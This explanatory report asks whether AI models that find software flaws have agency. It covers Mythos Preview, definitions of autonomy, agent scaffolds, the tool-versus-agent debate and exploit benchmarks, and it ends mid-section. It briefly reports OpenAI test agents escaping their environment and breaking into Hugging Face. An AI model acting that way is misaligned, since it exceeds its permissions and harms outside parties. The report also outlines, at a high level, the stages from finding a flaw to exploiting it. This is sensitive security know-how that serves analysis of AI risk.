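# Do AI systems that find security flaws have agency?

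## What does it mean to say that current AI systems lack agency?

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text in response to what a person or another program gives it. The text can be computer code, which current models read and write fluently. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that Anthropic was holding the model back because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks Anthropic's staff had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known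 for its security, for 27 years.

Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before models of similar strength spread. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and reported that the early partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company wrote that general release required safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. On 6 October 2026, it opened three tiers of access for qualified security professionals to models including the later Mythos 5.1.

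Some commentators were skeptical of the announcement. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan in Schneier on Security, mentions speculation that Anthropic simply lacked the processors to serve the model widely, and calls Mythos "a real but incremental step". In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared its score of 83.1% on a security benchmark with 66.6% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, and saw steady progress rather than the nightmare newspapers had described. These objections concern the size of the advance. A different objection is that the model does nothing with a flaw it has found unless a person directs it, because current AI systems have no agency.

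That doubt depends on a distinction between a flaw and its use, and computer security has standard terms for this. Suppose a drinks machine returns a customer's coins if she presses the refund button just as the can drops. The machine has a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone make it do what its owner does not allow. As long as the manufacturer does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day. A card listing the buttons to press, with their order and timing, is an exploit, which uses the flaw to get a result. In software, the exploit is usually working code. Someone can know about the flaw, and even write the card, without ever taking a free drink.

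### The argument, step by step

Written out, the doubt has five steps.

1. The model can find vulnerabilities in software.
2. Finding a vulnerability is not acting on it.
3. The developer describes no autonomous action by the model.
4. So the system is not an agent.
5. So the risk is smaller than it sounds.

People seldom state all five. A short version appeared in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a newsletter column, collected replies from a social network and summarized one group of them as claiming that "because agents have no agency, there is nothing to really worry about". The columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, rejects the argument, but it deserves a closer look because parts of it are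 right.

Steps 1 and 2 are sound, and step 1 is, if anything, too weak. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post of the same day, describes engineers with no formal security training who asked the model one evening to find a serious vulnerability and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The distinction in step 2 still holds, because writing an exploit is different from using it, and a working exploit on an engineer's screen has harmed nobody.

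Step 4, that the system is not an agent, does not follow from the earlier steps alone. It also requires that a developer would have described any autonomous action, which depends on what developers' documents are for. Finally, it requires "agent" to have a fixed meaning, which it does not.

Step 5 adds the assumption that a system that is not an agent can do little harm. This inference is separate from the earlier one, and either can fail while the other's conclusion is still true.

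A system can be an agent and pose almost no risk. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton consider a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room, checks the floor for dust from time to time and switches itself on when it finds some. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent, as long as we remember how limited its agency is. On their account, someone who applied step 4 to the vacuum cleaner would be wrong, though they would still have no need to worry about it.

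Suppose Mythos Preview never does anything except on request and so, in that sense, is not an agent. An engineer without security training can still ask it for an exploit and have one by morning, and so could a thief with the same access. The harm would then come from the person who asks. Anthropic said it restricted the model because this skill might spread to people who would not use it safely. It did not cite a fear that the model would attack anyone of its own accord. Saying that the model has no agency therefore does not address the company's stated concern.

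Step 5 can also fail without a thief. In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants that OpenAI's agents never replaced their original objective and were still trying to score well on the test, but he objects to people taking comfort from this. The paperclip maximiser, the best-known thought experiment about dangerous AI, is a machine whose only goal is the one its makers gave it, to make paperclips, and it does catastrophic damage by pursuing that goal too competently. If "it didn't go rogue" is also true of that machine, the phrase gives no reason to relax.

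Not everyone agrees that real systems would behave like the paperclip machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating all the world's resources, and she thinks the argument misunderstands how intelligence works. If she is right, the paperclip case is less likely, but it still doesn't follow that a system without goals of its own is safe, since it could cause harm in less spectacular ways. Mitchell warns that systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

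A weaker version of step 5 holds. If a system never acts outside its instructions, that removes one source of harm, and if it needs a skilled person at every stage, the number of skilled people limits what it can do. These are separate reassurances, and each depends on a different meaning of agency.

### Three things that people call agency

People who deny that AI systems have agency may be denying any of three things.

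Agency can mean autonomy, the ability to carry out many steps without a person directing or approving each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, ranging from systems that pause for approval at frequent checkpoints to systems that decide and execute by themselves. Agency can also mean acting outside what the user or operator asked for or allowed. A third possible meaning is having goals that come from the system itself and not from its instructions.

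The procedure that Carlini and colleagues used to test Mythos Preview shows how a model can work autonomously without setting its own goal. They placed a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in the program, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and either reported a flaw or answered that there was none. In almost all the cases where it found a flaw, no person intervened after the opening request. The model had a good deal of autonomy, but it was pursuing a goal that the testers had set.

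It is also possible to take an unrequested action, or to have goals of one's own, with little autonomy. Suppose a person asks an assistant program to draft a letter, and the program also sends it. Sending the letter was unrequested, but it took a single step and hardly any autonomy, and the program may have had no aim beyond helping with the letter. A junior clerk whose manager must sign every letter has almost no autonomy at work, but he has as many goals of his own as anyone else.

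Researchers do not divide the ground in the same way, which makes it easy to talk past one another. Chai and Railton decline to put agents on a single scale. They list seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the environment and the available behaviours
- having or acquiring goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- choosing between them
- planning and self-monitoring
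- learning from results
- autonomy, the exercise of the other six without outside control

On their account, a system has a profile across all seven, so whether it "has agency" is not a yes-or-no question. They also distinguish having a goal from originating one. A driverless taxi, for example, has a goal as soon as the passenger names a destination. They write that, for now, humans mostly specify the goals of AI systems, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans.

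The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on how people assign causes. The experiments vary a system's "self-directedness", which includes both being free from outside control and generating its own goals. A more autonomous system in these experiments may therefore also have more goals of its own.

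*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead ties autonomy to authority. An agent has a mandate when someone has authorised it to act on their behalf and can revoke the authorisation. It is autonomous at a given time if no such mandate is in force. The definition does not depend on where the agent's goals came from or on how long it can run without help, which the paper treats as a separate property called "operational self-sufficiency". By this definition, Mythos Preview was not autonomous during its night's work, however many steps it took, because the engineer who had set the task could call it off. An agent that no one had the authority to recall would be autonomous even if a person had written all its goals.

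These definitions serve different purposes, and none is wrong. A lawyer asking who is answerable for a system, for example, may well want the one about mandates. People go wrong when they establish a point about one kind of agency and use it to draw a conclusion about another. This report continues to use "autonomy" to mean taking many steps without a person directing or approving each one.

Experts have questioned each of the three. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, doubts autonomy. Two cybersecurity professors deny the others: Alan Woodward denies that OpenAI's agents did anything they were not asked to do, and Oli Buckley denies that the agents had goals of their own.

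In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Ziegler of XBOW calls a model "a brain without a body" and says it works best with a person whose skill matches its power. XBOW sells AI-powered security testing, so he has relevant experience and also a commercial interest. His claim is about how well the model works with and without an expert, which tests can settle.

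Woodward told Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, in effect replies that this confuses the task with the means. He says the agent was asked to solve a problem, but breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve it. Hobbhahn seems to have the stronger argument. A courier who drives through a shop window to deliver a parcel on time has done what the customer asked, but has also done something nobody asked for. Hobbhahn does not claim that the agent had malicious goals of its own, so he need not disagree with Buckley, who says in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that the models "didn't develop their own agenda".

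Some critics grant AI systems one kind of agency but deny them another. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, notes that a language model by itself "cannot break into anything", since it only produces text and ordinary software has to carry out the steps. He accepts that the two together devise long plans and execute them autonomously, but he scorns the idea that the model might develop malicious intent. Others deny both. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of "autonomy or intent" conveniently excuses OpenAI from responsibility. Her worry about responsibility is serious, but it does not depend on denying autonomy, because leaving a highly autonomous system unsupervised makes a company more responsible for what happens.

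The five-step argument changes depending on what "autonomous action" means in step 3. If it means autonomy, step 3 is false of the April announcement itself, where Anthropic wrote that the model had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities, and developed many of the exploits, "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". If it means unrequested action, the two April posts give step 3 some support, since Carlini and colleagues describe a model that finds and exploits flaws "when directed by a user to do so". But posts about what a model can do on request are poor evidence of what it does unasked, and the record of how such systems behave is better evidence. If it means having goals of its own, step 3 is barely relevant, because even a complete description of what a system did may not show whose goal it was pursuing.

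## What turns a language model into a system that acts?

Newport's remark that a language model cannot break into anything by itself is literally true. A language model takes in text and returns text. If the text only goes to a human reader, the model is working as a chat model, and any action that follows is the reader's. To get a system that acts, someone has to write a second program that looks for instructions in the model's output and carries them out. Engineers call this program a scaffold or harness, and the model and this program together make an agentic system.

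### The agent loop

The core of a scaffold is a loop. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), a report on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a cycle common to all AI agents, which takes input from a user and has a language model generate either a tool call or a reply. A tool is any ordinary program that the scaffold can run when the model's output asks for it, such as one that opens a file or searches the web. In outline, the loop looks like this:

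```
context = instructions + tool_list + task
for step in 1 to step_limit:
    output = model(context)
    if output is not a tool request:
        return output              # a final answer ends the run
    if permitted(output):
        result = run_tool(output)
    else:
        result = "permission refused"
    context = context + output + result
return "step limit reached"
```

The first line assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: general instructions, a list of tools with the format for requesting each, and the user's task. The scaffold passes this to the model, which returns text. If the text is an ordinary answer, the run ends. The model can also return a tool request, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to apply it to. In that case, the scaffold checks the request against its settings and runs the tool. It then adds the result,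 such as a file's contents or an error message, to the end of the context and calls the model again with the longer text. The run also ends if it reaches a limit the operator set in advance.

In this simple version, only the context carries over from one pass to the next. On the twentieth pass, the model receives a log of its nineteen earlier requests and their results. A model can take in only so much text at once, so a scaffold for long runs also needs ways to keep the log within that limit. Codex has several, according to InfoQ.

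Suppose a school librarian has a small program that calculates how many books each class borrows per pupil. It crashes with a divide-by-zero error. She pastes the program and the error into a chat model, which replies that some class probably has no pupils. She checks the pupil list and finds pupils in every class. When she tells the model this, it suggests comparing the class names in the pupil list with those in the loan records. She does, and finds that class 4B in the pupil list appears as 4b in the loan records. The program treats 4b as a separate class with no pupils and tries to divide its loans by zero.

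Now suppose she puts the same model in a loop and types a single instruction telling it to find out why the program crashes. The model outputs requests to read the program and then run it, and the scaffold returns the code and the error. The model makes the same wrong guess as before and requests the pupil list, which shows pupils in every class. It then requests the class names from both files, which show the mismatch. It requests a run on a copy of the records with 4b changed to 4B, and the program finishes normally. The model then outputs an explanation, which ends the loop.

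The guesses were the same both times, including the wrong one. With the chat model, the librarian did all the looking and running herself and could have stopped at any point. With the loop, she did nothing after her first sentence, and the wrong guess took up none of her time. But mistakes can also do more harm in a loop. If the chat model had advised her to delete the loan records, she could have ignored it. The loop would run the same advice as a tool request and delete the records unless the settings forbade it.

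### What differs from one system to another

Two systems with the same model and loop can differ greatly in what they can do. The librarian's system needs tools for reading files and running programs. If it also had a tool for sending email, the same model could write to every parent in the school. Permissions limit what a tool can do, for instance by letting the system read the loan records but not change them. The tools, permissions and network access that a system has in a given setting are its affordances, and an operator can change them without changing the model. Whoever builds the scaffold also decides what memory the system has. The bare loop keeps nothing once a run ends, but some scaffolds let the model save notes to a file and load them at the start of the next run.

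How long a system works alone depends partly on the model and partly on how long people let it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising.

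A scaffold may also stop and wait for a person's approval, either before every action or only before risky ones. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* describes an older scale of automation that runs up to level 10. At level 6, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action before going ahead, and at level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to. Claude Code's users can let it take every action without their approval. The same Anthropic study found that they did this in roughly 20% of sessions at first, and more often as they gained experience.

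Finally, either code or the model can choose the next step. An engineer can write a fixed sequence in which the model fills in one piece at a time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that find and fix vulnerabilities, reports that in 2024 language models mostly worked this way, for example by drafting a fix for an alert from another program. In the loop above, by contrast, what happens after the first tool result depends on what the model outputs next.

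### A scale of autonomy

Lbath and colleagues rate systems on a six-level scale modelled on car makers' levels of driving automation. A system's level depends on how much of the task the human still does.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advise a human, who performs every action |
| A2 | Perform the specific steps that a human sets out |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, but a human prepares each target or steps in when the system gets stuck |
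| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without any human intervention |
| A5 | Choose its own targets, work through many of them over a long time, and recover when something goes wrong |

The librarian's chat model would be at A1 and her loop at A4. Checking the results afterwards does not lower a system's level, even if an expert reviews all of them. A system qualifies for a level only if most of its results hold up, so running unattended is not enough for A4.

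On this scale, AI systems for vulnerability research rose from A2 in early 2024 to A4 by October 2025, some months before Mythos Preview. The survey is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and AI agents did much of the scoring. When two of its authors first scored 16 of the ratings themselves, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only 10. After they spelled out their rules and had the agents rescore everything, agreement on the highest level rose to 15 out of 16. A one-level gap between two systems may therefore mean little, but the rise from filling in steps to doing the whole task is large enough to hold up despite some disagreement about scoring.

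A5 covers two different situations in which a system chooses its own targets. An operator might ask a system to search the internet's most important software for flaws and let it decide where to begin, in which case every target it chose would be within the request. But the survey's evidence for A5 also includes OpenAI's agents targeting outside companies in July 2026, which nobody had asked them to do. The top of the scale therefore mixes autonomy with unrequested action, while the lower levels measure only autonomy.

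Other scales describe how people have set a system up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from what the system can do. Lbath and colleagues point out that scales of this kind can place one model at several levels. That seems right for someone who wants to know what a particular installation will do on its own, since the librarian's model was at two levels in one morning. A scale based on demonstrated results is more useful for finding out what is possible.

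### How Anthropic set up Mythos Preview

Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities used the same parts as the librarian's loop. The environment was a container that Carlini and colleagues isolated from the internet and other systems. The scaffold was Claude Code, and the task was a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model could read the source code, run the program, add code to reveal what the program was doing, and use a debugger, which lets a programmer examine a program as it runs.

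The engineers built a simple fixed sequence of steps around this loop. First, they had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, and one that handled data from the internet might get a 5. They then started many copies of the agent, each focused on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated files. Finally, they had another copy of the model check whether each reported flaw was real and interesting. Human specialists checked the most serious findings before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

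This is A4 on the scale above, since people chose which software to examine and the model did the rest. The fixed sequence also contributed a lot. For OpenBSD, the engineers ran the scaffold about a thousand times for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Some of the apparent persistence in the results therefore came from Anthropic paying for more attempts.

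Step 2 of the argument, that finding a vulnerability is not acting on it, remains true in this set-up. The model harmed no outside computer, and could not have done so if the container held. But it did act in order to find the flaws. Instead of only reading the code and reporting flaws, as a chat model would, it ran the program to check its guesses and used each result to choose the next test.

### Does all the agency lie in the scaffold?

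A critic might accept all this and still call the model a tool, because the model only produces text while the scaffold acts, so any agency belongs to the scaffold and the people who wrote it. This objection has some merit. Taking the `run_tool` line out of the loop turns an agentic system back into a chat model, and changing the permissions immediately changes what the system can do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes assessing a system's autonomy from its orchestration code, the software that connects the model to its tools. The code is scored for the impact the system can have and the oversight it is under. This method can work only if autonomy depends at least partly on the scaffold.

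But the scaffold cannot be the whole explanation, because the loop contains no plan. Its eleven lines contain nothing about crashes, pupils or class names, and could also be used to book a train. Everything specific that the librarian's system did, including dropping its first guess when the evidence contradicted it, came from the model's output. The critic's view fits the A2 systems of 2024 better, because an engineer had written the plan into their code.

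One test is to keep the scaffold and change the model. Carlini and colleagues searched for vulnerabilities with the same simple scaffold they had used in earlier exercises. When they repeated an earlier exploit-writing experiment on Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the older Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. If the experiment was the same, as Anthropic says, such a large difference is hard to attribute to the scaffold. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but it would gain little by inventing a weak score for a model it was already selling.

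Part of the difference between models comes from how developers train them. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers can then train it further inside a loop, by reinforcement learning. They give it a task, such as repairing a program, let it make dozens of tool requests, and score the outcome with an automatic check, such as whether the program now passes its tests. Training then makes the sequences of output that led to high scores more likely. The model scores nothing if it stops at the first error message, but it sometimes succeeds if it tries another approach. Over thousands of attempts, it becomes more likely to plan, check its results and keep going in any scaffold that allows it.

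It is difficult to judge from outside how much of a particular model's persistence comes from such training. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which emerged from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which supports a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, makes the stronger claim that AIs tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this. The training mechanism makes that plausible for persistence within a task, but it does not show that a model acquires a goal of its own that outlasts the task.

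The scaffold determines which actions are possible and when a person has a say, while the model determines which of those actions happen. The model needs the scaffold to act, as a locksmith needs tools, but the skill is in the model. A model sitting unused on a disk has no autonomy, but this is little reassurance, because any competent programmer can write the short program it needs to act.

### Tool AI

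People discussed whether to leave that part out long before language models could do much with it. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more capable than people. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, when it could be a tool.

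Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step, which is to calculate from some data which action would most increase some quantity. In the second step, a tool shows a person the result, along with the action's likely consequences and other options that scored well, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. He argued that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and that a very capable AI in tool mode would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

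Karnofsky's proposal contains two claims. The first is that a tool leaves the action to a person, so it has little autonomy. The second is that a tool doesn't want anything, so it has no reason to mislead the person reading its output. The second claim does not follow from the first. For example, a financial adviser who needs his client's signature for every transaction may still recommend the funds that pay him commission.

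Karnofsky also answered some likely objections. If a tool needs more data, he wrote, it can recommend how to collect it or use a safe set of simple actions that people have fixed in advance. People could drop particular review steps once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. If competition drives someone to build an agent anyway, he saw the remedy as security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

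Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would not remain mere tools. His first argument is economic. People want results more than advice on how to get them, and a person who must approve each step becomes the slowest part of the process. If the librarian took two minutes to approve each tool request and the model took ten seconds to produce one, an infinitely fast model would save only ten seconds in every 130, or about 8%, but removing the librarian would make the work thirteen times faster. As the model improves, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time.

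The delay from human approval may be justified, because a person who approves actions on a company's network may notice that the system is doing something the company does not want, even if the person is slower and less skilled than the system. Gwern doubts that the person adds much safety once the machine is good enough, and gives the example of "advanced chess", in which human players work with chess programs. Strong players first chose most of the moves themselves, then selected from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. In chess, though, the program and its user agree about what counts as winning, so the user doesn't have to watch for a program that is pursuing the wrong goal.

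The second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing but communicate. With enough data to learn when acting helps, it should therefore do at least as well, and it should often do better because it can choose what to find out. Gwern points to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. The librarian's program shows the same advantage on a small scale, since a model that can run the program finds out whether its guess is right, while a chat model has to wait for someone to tell it.

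Karnofsky allowed for approved ways of collecting data, which answers part of this, and Anthropic's container resembles what he had in mind. The model could experiment freely inside it and then produced a report for people to read. It worked as an agent, though its output was close to that of a tool. But Karnofsky imagined a "pre-determined, safe set of simple actions", and freely running and altering a program goes well beyond that. Unlike Google Maps, which needs no container, this arrangement is only as safe as its container.

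Gwern's argument about intelligence has held up less clearly than his economic one. Large language models acquired much of their general ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which is how he expected tools to learn. They began as tools, as Karnofsky had thought likely. But the text was full of people making and carrying out plans, and Gwern later added that he was surprised by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, imitated agents just by predicting text. This helps explain why putting a chat model in a loop works at all. Karnofsky also expected a tool to display its options and their scores, which language models do not do. They can explain an answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

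On the economic question, developers and users have mostly done what Gwern predicted. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* had described doing the same in ordinary office work. He would write something that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. Anthropic's staff have followed a similar course with Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

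Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it has reason to publicise such figures. They also come from programming, the field most favourable to agents. A programmer can quickly test whether an agent's work is any good, and can usually restore the previous version if it is not. Neither is true of a medical prescription or a bank transfer, so having a person check these may be well worth the time it takes.

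## How far is finding a flaw from exploiting it?

Security researchers treat finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate jobs that need different skills, though the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote overnight make them look like one. Until early 2026, AI systems were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The thought that a model only finds flaws is reassuring if turning a flaw into a usable attack still takes weeks of expert work, but much less so if the same model can do that work overnight.

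### The stages in between

Suppose a customer suspects that pressing refund at the wrong moment makes a drinks machine malfunction. She is still far from getting a free drink. She may be wrong, or she may be right but only able to jam the machine. Software researchers go through similar stages, from suspecting a flaw to confirming it to exploiting it.

| Stage | What the researcher has | What it takes |
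|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaw | A place in the code that looks wrong | Reading a lot of code closely and noticing an assumption that may not hold |
| Confirmation | Good reason to think the flaw is real | Checking whether some other part of the program already prevents the problem |
| Trigger | An input that makes the program fail, usually by crashing | Working out how data from outside reaches the faulty code |
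| Partial control | A failure that the researcher can steer, for example to read data that should be out of reach | Detailed knowledge of how the program uses the computer's memory |
| Working exploit | Code that reliably gets a chosen result, such as running the attacker's own program | Combining several partial effects in the right order |
| Chain | Several exploits that together get through layers of defence | Planning across different programs and finding a way past each layer |

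In security research, a proof of concept is an input that triggers a flaw, and a primitive is a reusable piece of partial control over a program. Triggering a flaw often confirms it, because a crash is good evidence that the flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports of memory errors that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were genuine. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, are harder to confirm because they don't cause a crash.

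The table applies to errors in how a program handles memory, which most of the experiments below use. Exploiting other flaws can take fewer stages. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD lets a stranger repeatedly crash a machine over the network. Triggering it is already an attack on a company that depends on the machine, although the attacker never gains any control. A login page that lets anyone in can also be exploited without primitives.

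### Two exploits, then 181

The best-known comparison of the stages comes from tests on Firefox. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic then gave the model the reported flaws and asked it to write exploits for them. To count, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target computer, which a web page should never be able to do. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two working exploits. It concluded that the model was much better at finding these flaws than at exploiting them, but said the gap was unlikely to last very long.

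In the repeat that Carlini and colleagues reported a month later, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes the design. The testers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and ran five trials from each, 250 in total. In each trial, the model had to examine the crashes, decide which ones could lead to an exploit and develop one of them. It scored half a point for a crash it could control and a full point for running its own code.

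Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 72% of trials. *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the system card's charts, gives the older Opus 4.6 0.8% for full exploits and 15.2% for any success. In a set of 250 trials, that is two full exploits and 36 cases of partial control, which is one stage short of an exploit.

Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, whichever category the run started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those two and found that Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs overall, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and only unreliably. A smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, did better once the two bugs were gone. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as the most promising but could not turn them into primitives, and that it made more progress when it had to look elsewhere.

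The testers had also removed Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker with one of these exploits would have needed another exploit to get past the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues describe a complete chain of such exploits for a browser. The model found the flaws and built the first exploit without help, but people then worked with it to make the result more severe.

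### Tests that score each stage

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two new academic benchmarks and an updated Anthropic benchmark. The most useful for this question is ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, which divides the path to an exploit into 16 capabilities grouped in five tiers. This helps show where an attempt failed, which a single success rate cannot do.

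*ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 old vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It has up to 300 turns to reach the highest capability it can. A program checks each capability and reruns the exploit under changed conditions, so that a lucky guess does not pass. V8's sandbox stays on. The model has no choice about whether to continue, since the task message forbids it to give up and tells it to keep working towards higher capabilities.

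Every model could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards primitives inside the V8 sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it, doing so for more than half the flaws. Mythos Preview reached the top tier, running its own code, for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the standard scaffold, though one did so for two flaws with a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts.

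The other academic benchmark, ExploitGym, starts one stage later. It has 898 vulnerabilities from V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and other open-source projects, and it supplies an input that already triggers each one. With two hours per task and the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview turned 157 of them into working exploits and Opus 4.6 turned 15. In another 69 tasks, Mythos Preview reached the goal through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Its success rate is low partly because many of the flaws probably cannot be exploited. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that 60% to 70% of them can. If the true figure is in the middle of that range, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

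Anthropic's own benchmark, SCONE-bench, tests finding and exploiting flaws together in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money by fixed rules. In a simulation of 12 recent thefts, Mythos Preview found and exploited every flaw within eight tries and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The result shows that one model can do both, but not whether the other models had more trouble finding the flaws or exploiting them.

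In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) separately timed how long models took to trigger a flaw and to exploit it. An N-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has disclosed and patched but that remains open on machines without the update. The models received the patches for 18 Firefox flaws and 21 Windows kernel flaws. They had to trigger each flaw and then turn it into an exploit. For Windows, the exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

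| Model | Firefox flaws triggered | Firefox flaws exploited | Windows flaws triggered | Windows flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |

The two models are about equally good at triggering flaws, but one is much better at exploiting them. On Windows, Opus 4.8 built most of the parts of an exploit in several trials but could not combine them. This suggests that assembling the parts was its hardest step, which is consistent with what Opus 4.6 had done on Firefox.

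Exploiting flaws was also slower and more expensive for Mythos Preview than triggering them. It triggered its first Firefox flaw in about 12 minutes and had its first working exploit in just under an hour, but all eight exploits took roughly 12 hours. On Windows, triggering 18 flaws cost about $2,200, or $120 each, while eight full exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each, about 16 times as much. A criminal who expects to earn more than $2,000 from taking over a machine could still afford that. These tests started from a patch, which showed the model roughly where to look, and the Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine.

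### Twenty attacks on decentralised finance

Anthropic ran most of these experiments on its own models. An outside test of another company's model showed a wide gap between finding flaws and exploiting them, and also how easily such a test can go wrong.

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, offers services such as loans through smart contracts instead of banks. A lending contract has to value a borrower's collateral, and may do so using current prices on the blockchain. In a price-manipulation attack, someone briefly distorts one of these prices, borrows more than the collateral is really worth and keeps the difference. Noticing that a price can be distorted is fairly easy, but profiting from it can take a long series of transactions that depend on one another.

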